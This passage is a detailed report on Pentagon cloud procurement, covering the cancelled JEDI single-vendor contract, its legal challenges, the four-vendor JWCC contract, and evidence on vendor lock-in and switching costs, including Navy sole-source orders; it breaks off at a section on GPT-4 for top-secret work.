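# The Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract and the question of AI vendor lock-in

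## Cloud providers, defense contracts and what lock-in means

The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, was a plan by the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025), to buy up to $10 billion of cloud computing from a single company over up to ten years. The Pentagon asked for bids in 2018, chose Microsoft in 2019 and cancelled the contract in 2021 after legal challenges from Amazon and Oracle. Much of the dispute was about whether the Pentagon should rely on one supplier for so much computing. The same concern now applies to AI, because the companies that rent computers to the military also sell it access to AI models. Whether JEDI is a useful guide to AI contracts depends on what the buyer relies on and how hard it would be to switch suppliers.

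### What the providers sell

A hyperscaler is a company that rents out computing from very large data centers worldwide. The relevant ones here are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Customers pay for what they use instead of building their own data centers. This can save money, but heavy use can more than cancel the savings, according to *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI*, a 2021 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

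The simplest product is infrastructure as a service, in which the customer rents processing power, storage and networking. The provider looks after the physical hardware, and the customer secures nearly everything that runs on it, from the operating system up. With platform as a service, the provider also runs the operating system and ready-made parts such as databases and analytics tools, and the customer brings its own applications. With software as a service, such as email, the provider runs the application too, and the customer mostly sets the rules for using it. The Defense Information Systems Agency, the Pentagon's information technology agency, sets out this division of duties in its *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), written for military program managers. Each step up saves the customer work but also tends to move more of its system into products that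 only one provider makes.

Cloud providers' newest product is access to AI models. A customer's program sends a request to a model running in the provider's data center, which returns an answer. Some of the models are the provider's own, and others come from separate developers. The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (July 2025) that AWS, Microsoft and Google were all strong in AI services, partly through partnerships with model developers. It also found that selling model access was still a relatively small part of their business and that AI played a limited role in customers' choice of cloud, though it expected AI to become more important over time.

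### How the Pentagon buys it

For cloud services, the Pentagon typically signs a framework contract that sets terms and prices, then makes the actual purchases through task orders. *Contracting Cone*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), calls the framework by its official name, an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contract. Officials choose this form when they expect a recurring need but can't predict its size, so under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) the government commits to buying only a minimum.

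Every framework of this kind has a ceiling, the most that the government may order. A ceiling is not a promise to spend. JEDI's $10 billion was a ceiling, and it assumed that the Pentagon would take up every option to stretch an initial two years to ten, as GAO's *Oracle America, Inc* (2018) records. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress and rules on complaints about contracts.)

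A single-award contract gives every order to one company, while a multiple-award contract lets several companies compete for orders. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), officials must, with some exceptions, give each company holding a multiple-award contract a "fair opportunity" to win each order above a small threshold. FAR's *Subpart 16.5* (2026) keeps a long-standing preference for multiple awards. At the time of JEDI, however, the regulation required the contracting officer to make a single award if any of six conditions applied, including that the cost of managing several contracts would outweigh the benefits.

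Under a contract with multiple vendors, the companies compete before an order goes out. But once an office has built a system on the winner's cloud, the other vendors are a real alternative only if the office can afford to move the system.

To hold military data, a provider needs both a contract and a security authorization, which is official approval to handle data at a given level of secrecy. The process starts with FedRAMP, a government-wide program for assessing cloud products. DISA then grants a provisional authorization at one of four "impact levels," numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6. Levels 1 and 3 are missing because DISA merged them into neighboring levels in a revision, as FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide* explained. Level 2 covers public and other low-sensitivity information, and level 4 covers controlled information that is sensitive but unclassified. Level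 5 extends to unclassified national security systems, and level 6 to classified data up to Secret. Top-secret work is governed by separate policies outside DISA's guide and may have to run on air-gapped machines, which are physically cut off from the internet.

Two details of this process matter for lock-in. First, DISA authorizes particular offerings, so a company's approval may not cover everything it sells. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*, for instance, ties its level 5 approval to specific products. A new AI service is therefore not automatically covered by the approval of the cloud it runs on. Second, after DISA approves a provider, each military office must still get its own system approved on that provider's cloud. AWS advertises its provisional authorization as reusable because it shortens this later step for every new system. This is marketing,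 but it also describes an advantage over any rival without the same approval.

### Where lock-in comes from

A buyer is locked in when leaving a supplier would cost so much that the buyer stays on worse terms. The switching cost is everything the buyer must spend or lose to move, including rebuilding, security approval and retraining. The Oxford economist Paul Klemperer says in *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005) that these costs arise whenever a customer makes an investment specific to its current seller and would have to repeat it for a new one.

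Lock-in is most visible with data. Cloud providers charge egress fees for moving data out of their clouds, so customers who have stored more pay more to leave. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, named these fees among its main concerns in its 2023 *Cloud services market study final report*.

Software is usually harder to move than data. An application on plain rented machines can often run on another provider's machines after modest changes. If its developers wrote it around one provider's own database and login system, they may have to rebuild much of it. CSIS noted that switching to a second cloud during an outage works only if the developers wrote the software for both. Portability is the ability to move data and applications to another supplier in usable form. A buyer pays for most of it at the start, before knowing whether it will ever want to leave.

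Security authorization can prevent or delay a switch to another provider. If no rival has approval at the level the buyer needs, the buyer can't move at any price until one gets it. If a rival does have it, the buyer must still take its own system through approval again. Staffing problems take longer to solve, because an office whose engineers have spent years on one provider's tools must retrain them or hire others.

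Contract terms can also affect lock-in. Customers often get discounts for committing to a level of spending, though the CMA concluded that rivals could profitably compete against these discounts and that, in their current form, the discounts did not harm competition. It was more critical of Microsoft's software licensing. Microsoft sometimes charges AWS and Google more for its programs than it charges customers of its own cloud, which makes leaving that cloud more expensive for anyone who needs the programs. Other contract terms can reduce lock-in. According to GAO, the JEDI solicitation required bidders to quote fixed prices for a portability plan and a portability test.

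Suppliers know all this when they bid, and they have reason to bid low for a customer who will find it hard to leave. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, call the result "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. In the simplest models it does the buyer no harm, since the early bargain exactly offsets the later markup. They think buyers usually do worse than that, and that on balance switching costs are more likely to raise prices than to lower them. Klemperer conceded that there was little convincing empirical work behind that view at the time, and pointed to limited laboratory results. The pattern is clearest where sellers negotiate prices with each customer, as they generally do for big defense contracts. A contract that fixes later prices in advance leaves the seller less room to raise them, and Farrell and Klemperer add that lock-in is "seldom absolute."

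### Depending on a cloud and depending on a model

An office that uses an AI model through a cloud may depend on the cloud, the model, or both. People often use the term "AI vendor lock-in" without distinguishing between these cases.

An office's stored data, applications and security approvals tie it to its cloud provider. Its ties to an AI model are the instructions staff wrote and tuned for that model, the tests showing that it does the job acceptably, and the habits people have formed around its strengths and mistakes. The office can switch to another developer's model without moving its data, as long as its cloud offers both models. It can also change clouds and keep the model, as long as the developer sells it through the new cloud at the same classification level. If only one cloud offers the model for classified work, leaving either supplier means leaving both.

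The JEDI dispute was about dependence on a cloud provider, while the removal of Anthropic's Claude models from military networks in 2026 was about dependence on a model. Having four cloud suppliers does not protect an office that relies on one developer's model if that model becomes unavailable on all four. Commercial evidence also gives some reason to treat the two kinds of dependence separately. In 2025 the UK's CMA saw only limited scope for demand for AI models to turn into demand for other cloud services, though it expected that scope to grow.

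### When moving pays

A buyer who cares only about money should move if

yearly saving × years left > switching cost

and otherwise stay. Take an invented example. An office pays its incumbent provider $10 million a year, a rival offers the same service for $8.5 million, and moving would cost $6 million. With three years left the office would save $4.5 million by moving, less than the move costs, so it stays. With five years left it would save $7.5 million, so it moves. Four years is the break-even point.

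The incumbent can do the same calculation. With three years left, it can charge up to $2 million a year more than the rival ($6 million spread over three years) and keep the customer. It charges only $1.5 million more, so it could raise its price by another $500,000 a year. With five years left, it can charge at most $1.2 million a year more than the rival, so it would have to cut its price to about $9.7 million to keep the customer.

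So the shorter the buyer's horizon, the higher the premium it will tolerate before switching. An office that counts on only the next two years would tolerate a premium of $3 million. This is a problem for public agencies. CMA's *Appendix K* records Oracle's argument that the law may forbid some of them to accept a short-term loss on switching in return for a long-term gain. Oracle has an interest in saying so because it wants to win customers from the market leaders, but the arithmetic supports its argument.

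The rule leaves out interest, the risk that the move goes wrong, and the chance that the rival offers to pay for the move. It also applies only if the office can stay with its current supplier. If that supplier withdraws, or the government orders it out, the office pays the $6 million regardless of how much it saves.

### How often cloud customers switch

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reported in its final decision of July 31, 2025 that fewer than 1% of customers change cloud provider in a year. Large customers are more likely than small ones to use several clouds, but they generally spend most of their money with one. In 2024, AWS and Microsoft each held 30–40% of the market for rented infrastructure in Britain and the European Economic Area, while Google held 5–10%.

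A low switching rate doesn't prove lock-in, since satisfied customers also stay. Some of the large customers in the CMA's *Appendix O* had never considered leaving because they liked their provider or had only recently started using it. But the CMA also found obstacles to switching, including egress fees, features and interfaces that differ between clouds, and staff skills that don't transfer. It concluded that such barriers lock customers into their first choice of provider. Microsoft rejected the findings and is quoted in TechRadar's *UK looks to stop "harmful" cloud domination by AWS, Microsoft* as saying that the cloud market had "never been so dynamic and competitive."

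Egress fees are probably not the main obstacle to switching cloud providers, though they get a lot of the attention. Customers interviewed for the CMA cited technical difficulty more often. One said that the fees had never exceeded 0.5% of its monthly bill and that the real burden of switching was time and effort. A normal month's bill doesn't include the cost of moving everything at once, so that figure somewhat understates the fees for switching. However, a large government department said that switching brought significant egress charges. The CMA also raised a problem with this evidence: a customer who gives up after estimating the engineering work may never calculate the egress fees.

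Some of these costs are now falling. AWS and Microsoft agreed to waive egress fees for British customers who switch, for at least 180 days, even if they move only one service, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (March 2026). In the European Union, providers must drop switching charges from January 12, 2027, according to the CMA's *Appendix N*. The CMA also expected AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work of switching, "at least to a degree." That could matter more than the fee waivers if engineering is the larger cost. The CMA saw no material progress on Microsoft's licensing and planned a formal investigation of the company's business software from May 2026.

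The 1% figure describes the general cloud market, not the Pentagon. A military office faces most of the same costs and must also repeat its security approvals.

### Outline of events, 2017–2026

According to GAO, the deputy secretary of defense ordered a faster move to commercial cloud services in September 2017, and the Pentagon asked for bids on JEDI in July 2018. Microsoft won the contract in October 2019, but the Pentagon terminated it on July 6, 2021, facing possible further delay in the courts, according to CSIS. The Pentagon awarded the replacement contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), to AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in 2022. In 2024 Microsoft introduced a service for top-secret work built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The forced replacement of Anthropic's models on military networks followed in 2026.

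## Court and audit records: the single-vendor JEDI contract, 2018–2021

GAO, the Court of Federal Claims (which hears contract suits against the US government) and the Pentagon's inspector general all examined the Pentagon's internal files on JEDI. Their rulings and reports are the best evidence of why officials wanted one main supplier and how they hoped to avoid being locked in to it.

### What the Pentagon wanted to buy

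By May 2018, Pentagon offices had started more than 500 cloud projects, each managed and secured separately, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020). James Mattis, then secretary of defense, told the inspector general that he had worried about systems with uneven security that could not share information.

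In the JEDI solicitation of July 26, 2018, the Pentagon asked for cloud infrastructure and platform services for unclassified, secret and top-secret work, from the United States to troops in the field. The contract would last two years, and the Pentagon could then extend it by three years, another three and a final two. The Pentagon guaranteed the winner only $1 million in orders, against a ceiling of $10 billion.

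The Pentagon aimed to host 80% of its existing applications on JEDI, which a single company would operate. Planners expected another 10% to run in data centers and 10% to go to at least one other commercial cloud.

The precedent was a 2013 contract between the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and Amazon, which the CIA signed on behalf of the US intelligence agencies and which was widely reported to be worth $600 million. A Pentagon official who met with the CIA said it had chosen one vendor because its staff knew too little about cloud computing to connect and secure several. Using one vendor also let the CIA place orders faster, without holding a competition each time. In March 2019 the CIA announced that its next cloud contract would use several vendors, and the official said its staff now had the skills to manage them. The Pentagon meant to learn in the same way, and called JEDI a "pathfinder."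 But the CIA announced its change about five years after its cloud opened, while JEDI could have run for ten years.

### The case for one vendor

The contracting officer gave most of the Pentagon's reasons for using a single vendor in a memo of July 17, 2018. The deputy director of the Defense Digital Service, the in-house technology team that started the project, added to them at a GAO hearing.

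The contracting officer expected a better price from a single vendor. Any winner would have to spend heavily on classified facilities and field equipment before earning much. A company sure of every order could count on recovering that money, while companies sharing the orders would charge more to cover the risk. This reasoning is plausible for the opening bid. However, Farrell and Klemperer's "bargain-then-ripoff" pattern also predicts a low opening bid, so such a bid doesn't show that one vendor would be cheaper over ten years.

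She also expected a single vendor to lower administrative costs. She estimated that each order would cost $127,851.84 to administer with several vendors and $2,595.71 with one. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General, she assumed 4,032 orders a year and put the saving at more than $500 million over ten years. These figures are inconsistent, because saving about $125,000 on each of 4,032 orders comes to $505 million, which matches her ten-year total only if 4,032 is the number of orders for the whole decade. At 4,032 orders a year, the saving would be about $5 billion, or half the contract's ceiling.

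The inspector general asked for the calculations behind the estimates and received none. The officer said the estimates came from her team's professional experience. Even if the $500 million figure is right, it is 5% of the contract's $10 billion ceiling. If the Pentagon had spent the full amount, competition that cut prices by more than 5% would have saved more than that.

She argued that connections between clouds create security risks. Inside one cloud, she wrote, a vendor can separate users into isolated compartments, "like a honeycomb," and most of the protection is automatic. Staff have to configure connections between clouds by hand, and each mistake gives an attacker a possible way in.

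The Defense Digital Service official was more worried about staff expertise. He testified that moving the Pentagon's many systems onto one vendor's cloud was already a big job, and that he didn't think the Pentagon could do it well with several vendors at once.

The contracting officer also argued that the military needed to pool its data to get the most from data analytics and machine learning, and that spreading the data across several vendors' clouds would hinder this.

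The arguments about security, staff and data all assume that connecting two clouds is hard. If so, moving from one to the other is probably hard too. If the Pentagon had wanted to leave JEDI, it would have faced much of the same manual work, possibly with the same shortage of experts. The stronger these arguments were, the more reason the Pentagon had to worry about lock-in.

In *Oracle America, Inc. v. The United States*, the Claims Court judge Eric Bruggink (2019) quotes notes from a September 2017 planning meeting that describe the secretary of defense and his deputy as "afraid of vendor lock in." Yet when the program office compared its options in April 2018, it saw no disadvantage in using a single vendor. It judged that one vendor would fully meet seven of its eight objectives and that several vendors would fully meet four (three, according to the inspector general). The objectives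 included security, ease of use and central management, but not the ability to change suppliers, so the scores did not directly account for lock-in.

### The case for several vendors, and the terms for leaving

The Pentagon received 64 responses when it asked industry for advice in late 2017, and its market research found that most of the industry recommended several vendors. Microsoft argued that competition drives innovation and that relying on one cloud would create "a single point of failure." IBM warned that under a single award the Pentagon would have less access to new products and the rollout would be more likely to fail. Google and Oracle also opposed a single award. Amazon thought that one cloud would be more consistent and easier to maintain, though it conceded that several awards might attract fewer legal protests.

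The companies' interests explain much of this disagreement. Amazon, which the press generally treated as the favorite, had the most to gain from a contract with one winner. Microsoft criticized the single-winner design but later won the contract.

The Pentagon planned for a possible exit. Patrick Shanahan, the deputy defense secretary, told the inspector general that he had favored a single vendor but wanted options that would let the Pentagon leave early. The contract allowed the Pentagon to decline to continue after two, five or eight years. Bidders had to price a portability plan and a portability test, and explain how the Pentagon could export all its data. They also had to sell basic computing, storage and networking without requiring customers to buy their other software.

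Other terms limited what the vendor could charge. If it cut a public price, it had to offer the Pentagon the same cut on unclassified services within 45 days. New unclassified services could not cost more than the public price, apart from fees set in the contract. The Pentagon also wanted a vendor that had to keep improving to satisfy commercial customers, so it required that the Pentagon account for less than half of the vendor's cloud usage and the US government for less than half of its cloud revenue.

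These terms would have given the Pentagon some of the bargaining power of customers who could still choose among vendors. They were weaker for classified work, where the vendor could charge a premium and each bidder proposed how much of any public price cut to pass on. They also dealt more with prices and data than with the cost of rebuilding software and retraining staff, which is usually the harder part of switching vendors.

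### Oracle's protest

Oracle challenged the solicitation at GAO in August 2018, lost in November, and sued in the Court of Federal Claims the next month. It argued, among other things, that the single award broke two rules.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation requires agencies to prefer multiple awards unless one of six conditions applies. The contracting officer cited three: better terms from one vendor, the cost of administering several contracts, and the government's best interests. Both GAO and the court found her justification reasonable. Neither decided whether one vendor was the better choice, since the law leaves that judgment largely to the agency.

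The second was a 2008 law that generally bans single awards above $100 million, a threshold that inflation adjustments had raised to $112 million. William Bryson (2020), in *Oracle America, Inc. v. United States*, the later appeal ruling, lists the four exceptions:

- The orders are so closely related that only one company can efficiently do the work.
- The contract provides only for fixed-price orders, with prices established in the contract for specific tasks.
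- Only one company is qualified and able to do the work at a reasonable price.
- Exceptional circumstances make a single award necessary in the public interest.

Ellen Lord, the under secretary of defense for acquisition, chose the fixed-price exception. The CIA had used the first exception for its cloud contract. A Pentagon lawyer told the inspector general that the first exception wouldn't work for JEDI because the Pentagon believed more than one company could do the job. That belief also ruled out the third exception, and agencies rarely used the fourth.

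Bruggink ruled that the fixed-price exception did not fit the contract. Cloud services change quickly, so the Pentagon had included a clause that let the vendor add new ones during the contract's ten years. Bruggink pointed out that a contract can't establish a price for a service that doesn't exist yet. Lord had reasoned that each new service would have a fixed price once it was in the catalog, but he thought this amounted to saying that "these are established fixed prices for specific services because we say they are."

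GAO had accepted the Pentagon's reading in 2018, partly because Oracle's reading would have ruled out many ordinary framework contracts. The inspector general also found the Pentagon's position consistent with the law. But the judge had pointed out that after the award, the Pentagon could buy these new services under JEDI only from the winner, with no further competition. That restriction matters for lock-in, and it would have applied to any AI service that the winner developed later and the Pentagon added to the contract.

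Oracle still lost because it couldn't show that the error had deprived it of a substantial chance of winning. Bidders needed at least three data centers in the United States, at least 150 miles apart. Each center had to support infrastructure and platform services authorized at the FedRAMP "moderate" level by the time bids were due. Oracle admitted that it didn't meet the authorization requirement.

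Oracle argued that the Pentagon might have set different requirements for a contract with several vendors. The judge disagreed. The requirement Oracle had failed to meet was the Pentagon's minimum security standard for its least sensitive data, and he reasoned that using more vendors would only increase the security concerns. He concluded that Oracle would have been excluded either way, so the legal error had not harmed it. The appeals court upheld the result in September 2020.

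By then the Pentagon had rejected Oracle's bid under a different requirement, the limit on the Pentagon's share of a vendor's usage. The evaluators calculated that JEDI would take up 50.79% of the storage in use on Oracle's cloud, just over the 50% limit, and they found other faults as well. IBM failed the data-center requirement. The court counted four bidders, while the inspector general counted seven proposals. Only Amazon and Microsoft remained, so splitting the contract under the same requirements might have produced just two suppliers.

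### Amazon's suit and the inspector general's inquiry

The Pentagon awarded JEDI to Microsoft on October 25, 2019. Amazon sued on December 9, alleging serious errors in the evaluation and improper pressure from President Donald Trump. Trump had often criticized Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, who owns *The Washington Post*. In July 2019 Trump said he had received "tremendous complaints" about the contract and would look at it closely. A former speechwriter for Mattis later wrote that Trump had told Mattis in 2018 to "screw Amazon" out of a chance to bid, and that Mattis said he would not do it.

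On February 13, 2020, the Claims Court ordered the Pentagon to stop work on the contract. Its reason was narrower than the bias claim. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General, the court thought Amazon was likely to show that evaluators had wrongly assessed part of Microsoft's proposal for one pricing scenario.

The inspector general published his own findings in April. He concluded that the decision to use one vendor was lawful, that the entry requirements were reasonable, and that the Pentagon had followed its selection procedures. He did not judge whether Microsoft's bid was better than Amazon's.

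The inspector general found misconduct by two Pentagon officials. Deap Ubhi, a product manager, worked on JEDI's early planning while negotiating a job with Amazon, and lied about it. Stacy Cummings took part in meetings about the contract while owning between $15,001 and $50,000 of Microsoft stock. The inspector general concluded that neither had affected the outcome. He also found that, after the award, the Pentagon mistakenly sent Amazon confidential evaluations of Microsoft's bid.

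The inspector general could only partly determine Trump's role because Pentagon lawyers told several witnesses not to answer questions about their communications with the White House, citing a "presidential communications privilege." The White House later offered written answers to some questions, subject to its own review, but did not say how many it would allow. The inspector general declined because the answers might have been incomplete and he could not have asked follow-up questions.

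The officials who scored the bids and chose Microsoft told the Pentagon's inspector general that nobody had pressured them. The White House and even senior Pentagon leaders did not know who most of these officials were. This is good evidence against direct pressure on the evaluators, but much weaker evidence about what passed between the White House and the Pentagon's leaders, because the presidential communications privilege protected those exchanges.

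The inquiry also showed how little officials had written down. Witnesses disagreed about who had decided to use a single vendor. One identified Shanahan, who said he didn't recall making the final decision. The contracting officer identified Lord, who said that others had drafted her legal finding and that she had relied on a lawyer's spoken advice. The inspector general recommended that the Pentagon consider requiring more documentation for contracts of this size.

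### The cancellation, and what never ran

The Pentagon re-evaluated the bids and confirmed its choice of Microsoft in September 2020, but said work could not start immediately because of the court's order. In April 2021 the court refused to dismiss Amazon's claim of bias. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI on July 6, saying the contract no longer met its needs because its requirements had changed, it understood cloud computing better and the industry had advanced. It announced that the multi-vendor JWCC would replace it.

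In 2018 the Pentagon wanted a single vendor partly because it had too few experts to manage several. In 2021 one of its stated reasons for cancelling JEDI was that it now knew enough to move on. This undercuts that part of the 2018 case, because the Pentagon could not have learned much of what it knew from running JEDI.

The court's order came only 111 days after the award, and no substantial military work ever ran on the contract. The Pentagon never reached the first extension decision, due in October 2021, when it would have had to weigh staying against leaving. As far as is publicly known, it also never ran the portability test on a working system. Nobody can tell from JEDI how much a move would have cost or whether Microsoft would have used its position to charge more, so people who cite it as a lesson about lock-in are inferring that lesson from the contract's design.

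JEDI is better evidence that a single-winner contract can cause delay. Nearly three years after asking for bids, the Pentagon had no working service from it. Because up to $10 billion would go to one company, each loser had a strong reason to sue, and the program office had listed protests as a risk in April 2018. Choosing several winners might have led to fewer lawsuits, as Amazon had suggested, though a company left out of a shared contract can also sue. The mistake that led to the court's order could also have happened in a competition with more than one winner.

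The CIA's contract would be a better test of lock-in, because the intelligence agencies used that cloud for years. The inspector general reported that the CIA felt ready to add vendors, but did not say whether it had moved any systems away from Amazon or what that had cost.

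## Contract and deployment records: four clouds since 2022, and GPT-4 for top-secret work

JWCC, the contract that replaced JEDI, provides better evidence on lock-in. Military offices have placed well over a hundred orders under it, and they must explain why in writing when they skip competition among its four vendors. Those explanations and the bids on competitive orders are the best available test of whether having several vendors under contract gives an office a real choice when it buys.

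### How JWCC works

The Pentagon awarded JWCC to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022, 17 months after announcing it. Lopez (2022) reported in *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability* that offices can buy directly from the four companies, without a reseller, at unclassified, secret and top-secret levels and at commercial prices or lower. According to RTTNews, the vendors share a ceiling of $9 billion, and the Pentagon sets money aside only when it places an order. The contract could run until December 2027 if the Pentagon uses both one-year extensions.

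An office that wants cloud services takes its requirements to DISA, which runs the contract. DISA's staff help the office compare the vendors' services and supply templates for the paperwork. The process takes 45 business days on average, according to *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud*, an article from AFCEA, a military communications association. Normally all four vendors can compete, but an office can choose one without competition if it shows that the work is so "unique or highly specialized" that only that company can do it to the required standard.

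### What the four vendors have sold

Orders have grown quickly. Fierce Network's *Pentagon's JWCC task orders top half a billion dollars* reported 47 task orders about 15 months after the award, worth $621 million over their full life. By late 2025, according to MeriTalk's Lisbeth Perez, DISA officials put the total at more than $3.9 billion as of the last fiscal year, apparently the one that ended that September.

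In June 2026 Alee Long, DISA's program manager for JWCC, said the contract had passed 200 orders. AFCEA reported their combined value as "just over $7 million," the newest published total. That figure is unusable because some single orders are worth many times as much. Long may well have said "billion," which would fit the trend, but no other published figure confirms it.

DISA officials have not said how the money divides among the vendors. Sweetspot's *JWCC*, a page from a company that tracks federal contracts, gave this split in June 2026:

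| Vendor | Money committed | Share | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $390.2 million | 52% | 77 |
| Microsoft | $237.0 million | 32% | 79 |
| Oracle | $95.2 million | 13% | 20 |
| Google | $21.6 million | 3% | 14 |

The table covers only the roughly $744 million that the government has already committed, so its total is far below the $3.9 billion. An order can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars over its life while the office commits the money a little at a time.

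Amazon and Microsoft together have 84% of the committed money. They were also the two finalists for JEDI, so their lead may mostly reflect who had classified data centers and military customers first. Offices may also prefer their products. The totals don't show whether customers stay with Amazon by choice or because they can't leave.

### The Navy's orders with all four

The Navy provides the best evidence that military offices can choose between vendors in practice. In December 2025 it announced that Google and Oracle had won competitive orders for its cloud services (Gamboa and Nguyen, 2025, *Department of the Navy Awards Cloud Computing Task Orders*). By June 2026 its cloud purchasing office, the Neptune Cloud Management Office, had orders with all four vendors, and Navy and Marine Corps offices could buy through any of them. Google and Oracle both hold DISA approval up to level 6, so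 offices with secret data can consider them too.

Neptune expects this to make prices more competitive and reduce dependence on any one provider, though its announcement gave no figures for either. It also expects to save money by combining all of the Navy's business with each provider into one large order, because providers give bigger discounts on bigger contracts. Those discounts give the Navy a reason to concentrate its spending instead of spreading it across providers.

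An office that is building something new can benefit from all this straight away. Offices with systems already running are in a different position.

### Two Navy systems that stayed put

In September 2025 the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which is responsible for the Navy's ships, placed two JWCC orders without competition, one with Amazon and one with Microsoft. Both were for "lift and shift" work, which means moving a running system into a new environment with as little change as possible. In each case NAVSEA concluded that only the company already hosting the system could do the work.

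NAVSEA's *Justification & Approval for Federal Acquisition Regulation Subpart 16.5 Acquisitions* explains the reasons for the Microsoft order. Fifteen Navy organizations relied on the system, some of them for secret work. Its builders had used Microsoft's own products throughout, including its databases, encryption-key store, monitoring tools and system for running containers (packages that hold an application and everything it needs to run). One Microsoft service moved data between the unclassified and secret sides. Other vendors sold similar services, but the Navy had verified only Microsoft's for the types and volumes of data involved.

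To change vendors, the government would have to rebuild the system "from the ground up" and put it through security approval again, while still paying for the old one. Washington Technology's *Navy awards Microsoft sole-source cloud contract, admits vendor lock-in risk* (2025) brought the case to wider attention.

NAVSEA asked the other vendors, and in April 2025 Amazon, Google and Oracle each replied that they could not support the full system in its current configuration or in the time available. This was not much of a market test, because the current configuration was made of Microsoft products and only Microsoft could match it. Given enough time, another vendor might have been able to do the same job in a different way.

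The Navy blacked out its estimate of the switching cost in the public version of the justification. The figures became public when G2 Ops, a small company that had been operating NAVSEA's existing cloud environment, protested both orders and lost. *G2 Ops, Inc* (2026), GAO's ruling on the $64.6 million Microsoft order, records that leaving Microsoft would cost an estimated $80 million and take at least 36 months. GAO's ruling on the $75.7 million Amazon order, also titled *G2 Ops, Inc* (2026), gives $75 million and at least 36 months for leaving Amazon.

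A buyer should switch vendors only if the savings would exceed the cost of moving. The Microsoft order lasts three years at most, and a move would have finished at about the time it ran out. Even a rival that charged nothing would have saved the Navy $64.6 million, less than the cost of moving. Replacing Amazon with a free rival would have roughly broken even. If the whole Microsoft order is treated as running costs, it comes to about $21.5 million a year, so a rival 40% cheaper would take more than nine years to recover the cost of moving.

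The estimates may be too high, however, because the officials who made them were arguing that competition would be pointless. They also gave the same figure, 36 months, for two different clouds, and GAO did not test the estimates. G2 Ops argued mainly that the work used technology it had developed under a small-business research program, and GAO disagreed. G2 Ops also challenged the justification for the Amazon order, but GAO dismissed that complaint because only a company that holds a JWCC contract can make it. Under that rule, only three companies could have challenged the justification for the Microsoft order, and all three had already told the Navy that they couldn't do the job as specified. G2 Ops took its research-program argument about the Microsoft order to the Court of Federal Claims in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft's Cloud Award Violates Research Program, Suit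 Says* (2026).

Even if the true cost were half the estimate, these would be clear cases of lock-in. JWCC did not cause the lock-in, because NAVSEA had been using Microsoft's cloud under an earlier contract since 2021, and the engineers had made the important design choices before the Navy could order from four vendors. NAVSEA already had one system tied to Amazon and another tied to Microsoft, but using both vendors did not make either system easier to move.

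G2 Ops also told GAO that Microsoft had refused several requests to renew its license to resell Azure, Microsoft's cloud. G2 Ops said it could get a license from another reseller, but a company that needs its supplier's permission to sell a product is badly placed to compete with that supplier for the same order.

### A $398 million order with one bidder

The Missile Defense Agency's largest known JWCC order, which went to Amazon in April 2026, is harder to interpret. It is worth up to $397.6 million over about two and a half years and covers cloud services from level 5 up to top secret. The contract tracker HigherGov lists it as open to all the JWCC vendors, with one bid received.

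Amazon was very probably the incumbent. The order covers the agency's "current and future" cloud environment, according to OrangeSlices' *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026), so at least part of it continues existing work. A year earlier, the agency filed a justification for moving its level 5 and level 6 cloud onto JWCC. GovContractFinder's *Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Transition Package 2 IL5 and IL6 cloud* lists that move under the same contract number as Amazon's 2026 order.

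The other vendors' reasons for not bidding are not public, so the single bid doesn't prove lock-in. Incumbency would explain it, since a rival would have had only two and a half years to recover the cost of rebuilding the agency's systems. But the order also includes some of the most restricted categories of top-secret work, and the other vendors may have lacked approval for them, or may have judged their chances too low to justify the cost of bidding.

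The Missile Defense Agency doesn't depend on Amazon for everything. *Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 1* (2026) describes a companion order that the agency placed without competition, under the contract number that NAVSEA gives for Microsoft. So the agency, like NAVSEA, seems to have two suppliers doing separate work, neither of which faced a competing bid.

DISA has had the same trouble with its own network. In December 2025, it bought 90 days of Azure subscriptions from a reseller without competitive bidding, as a stopgap, according to GovContractFinder's *DoDNet Microsoft Azure Cloud Usage Subscriptions*.

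### The next contract

DISA plans to replace JWCC with the JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace, which will have three contracts: one for hyperscalers, one for software and platform services and smaller infrastructure providers, and one for start-ups and small businesses. The marketplace is meant to let offices buy any cloud service that DISA has provisionally authorized, according to a May 2026 DISA notice on the contract site FedOps.

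DISA opened bidding on the hyperscaler contract in September 2026, with a ceiling of $21.6 billion over ten years and offers due on October 6. It had announced no award by early December. Like JWCC, the contract will have several winners. *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* (Edwards, 2026) lists seven tasks that vendors must perform. One is data transfer and portability, which covers moving data and applications within and outside a vendor's cloud in standardized formats.

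That would have made NAVSEA's data easier to move, but the applications that rely on Microsoft's key store and monitoring tools would still have needed rewriting. A portability clause binds the vendor, but it doesn't stop a customer's engineers from building on proprietary services, which are often the quickest way to get something working.

As a more direct remedy, NAVSEA said future development would use open container standards that are not tied to one provider. This should make later moves between providers cheaper, but it does little for existing software.

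### GPT-4 behind an air gap

An office that has a contract with a cloud provider may still be unable to get the AI model it wants, because nobody has installed that model on the network the office uses.

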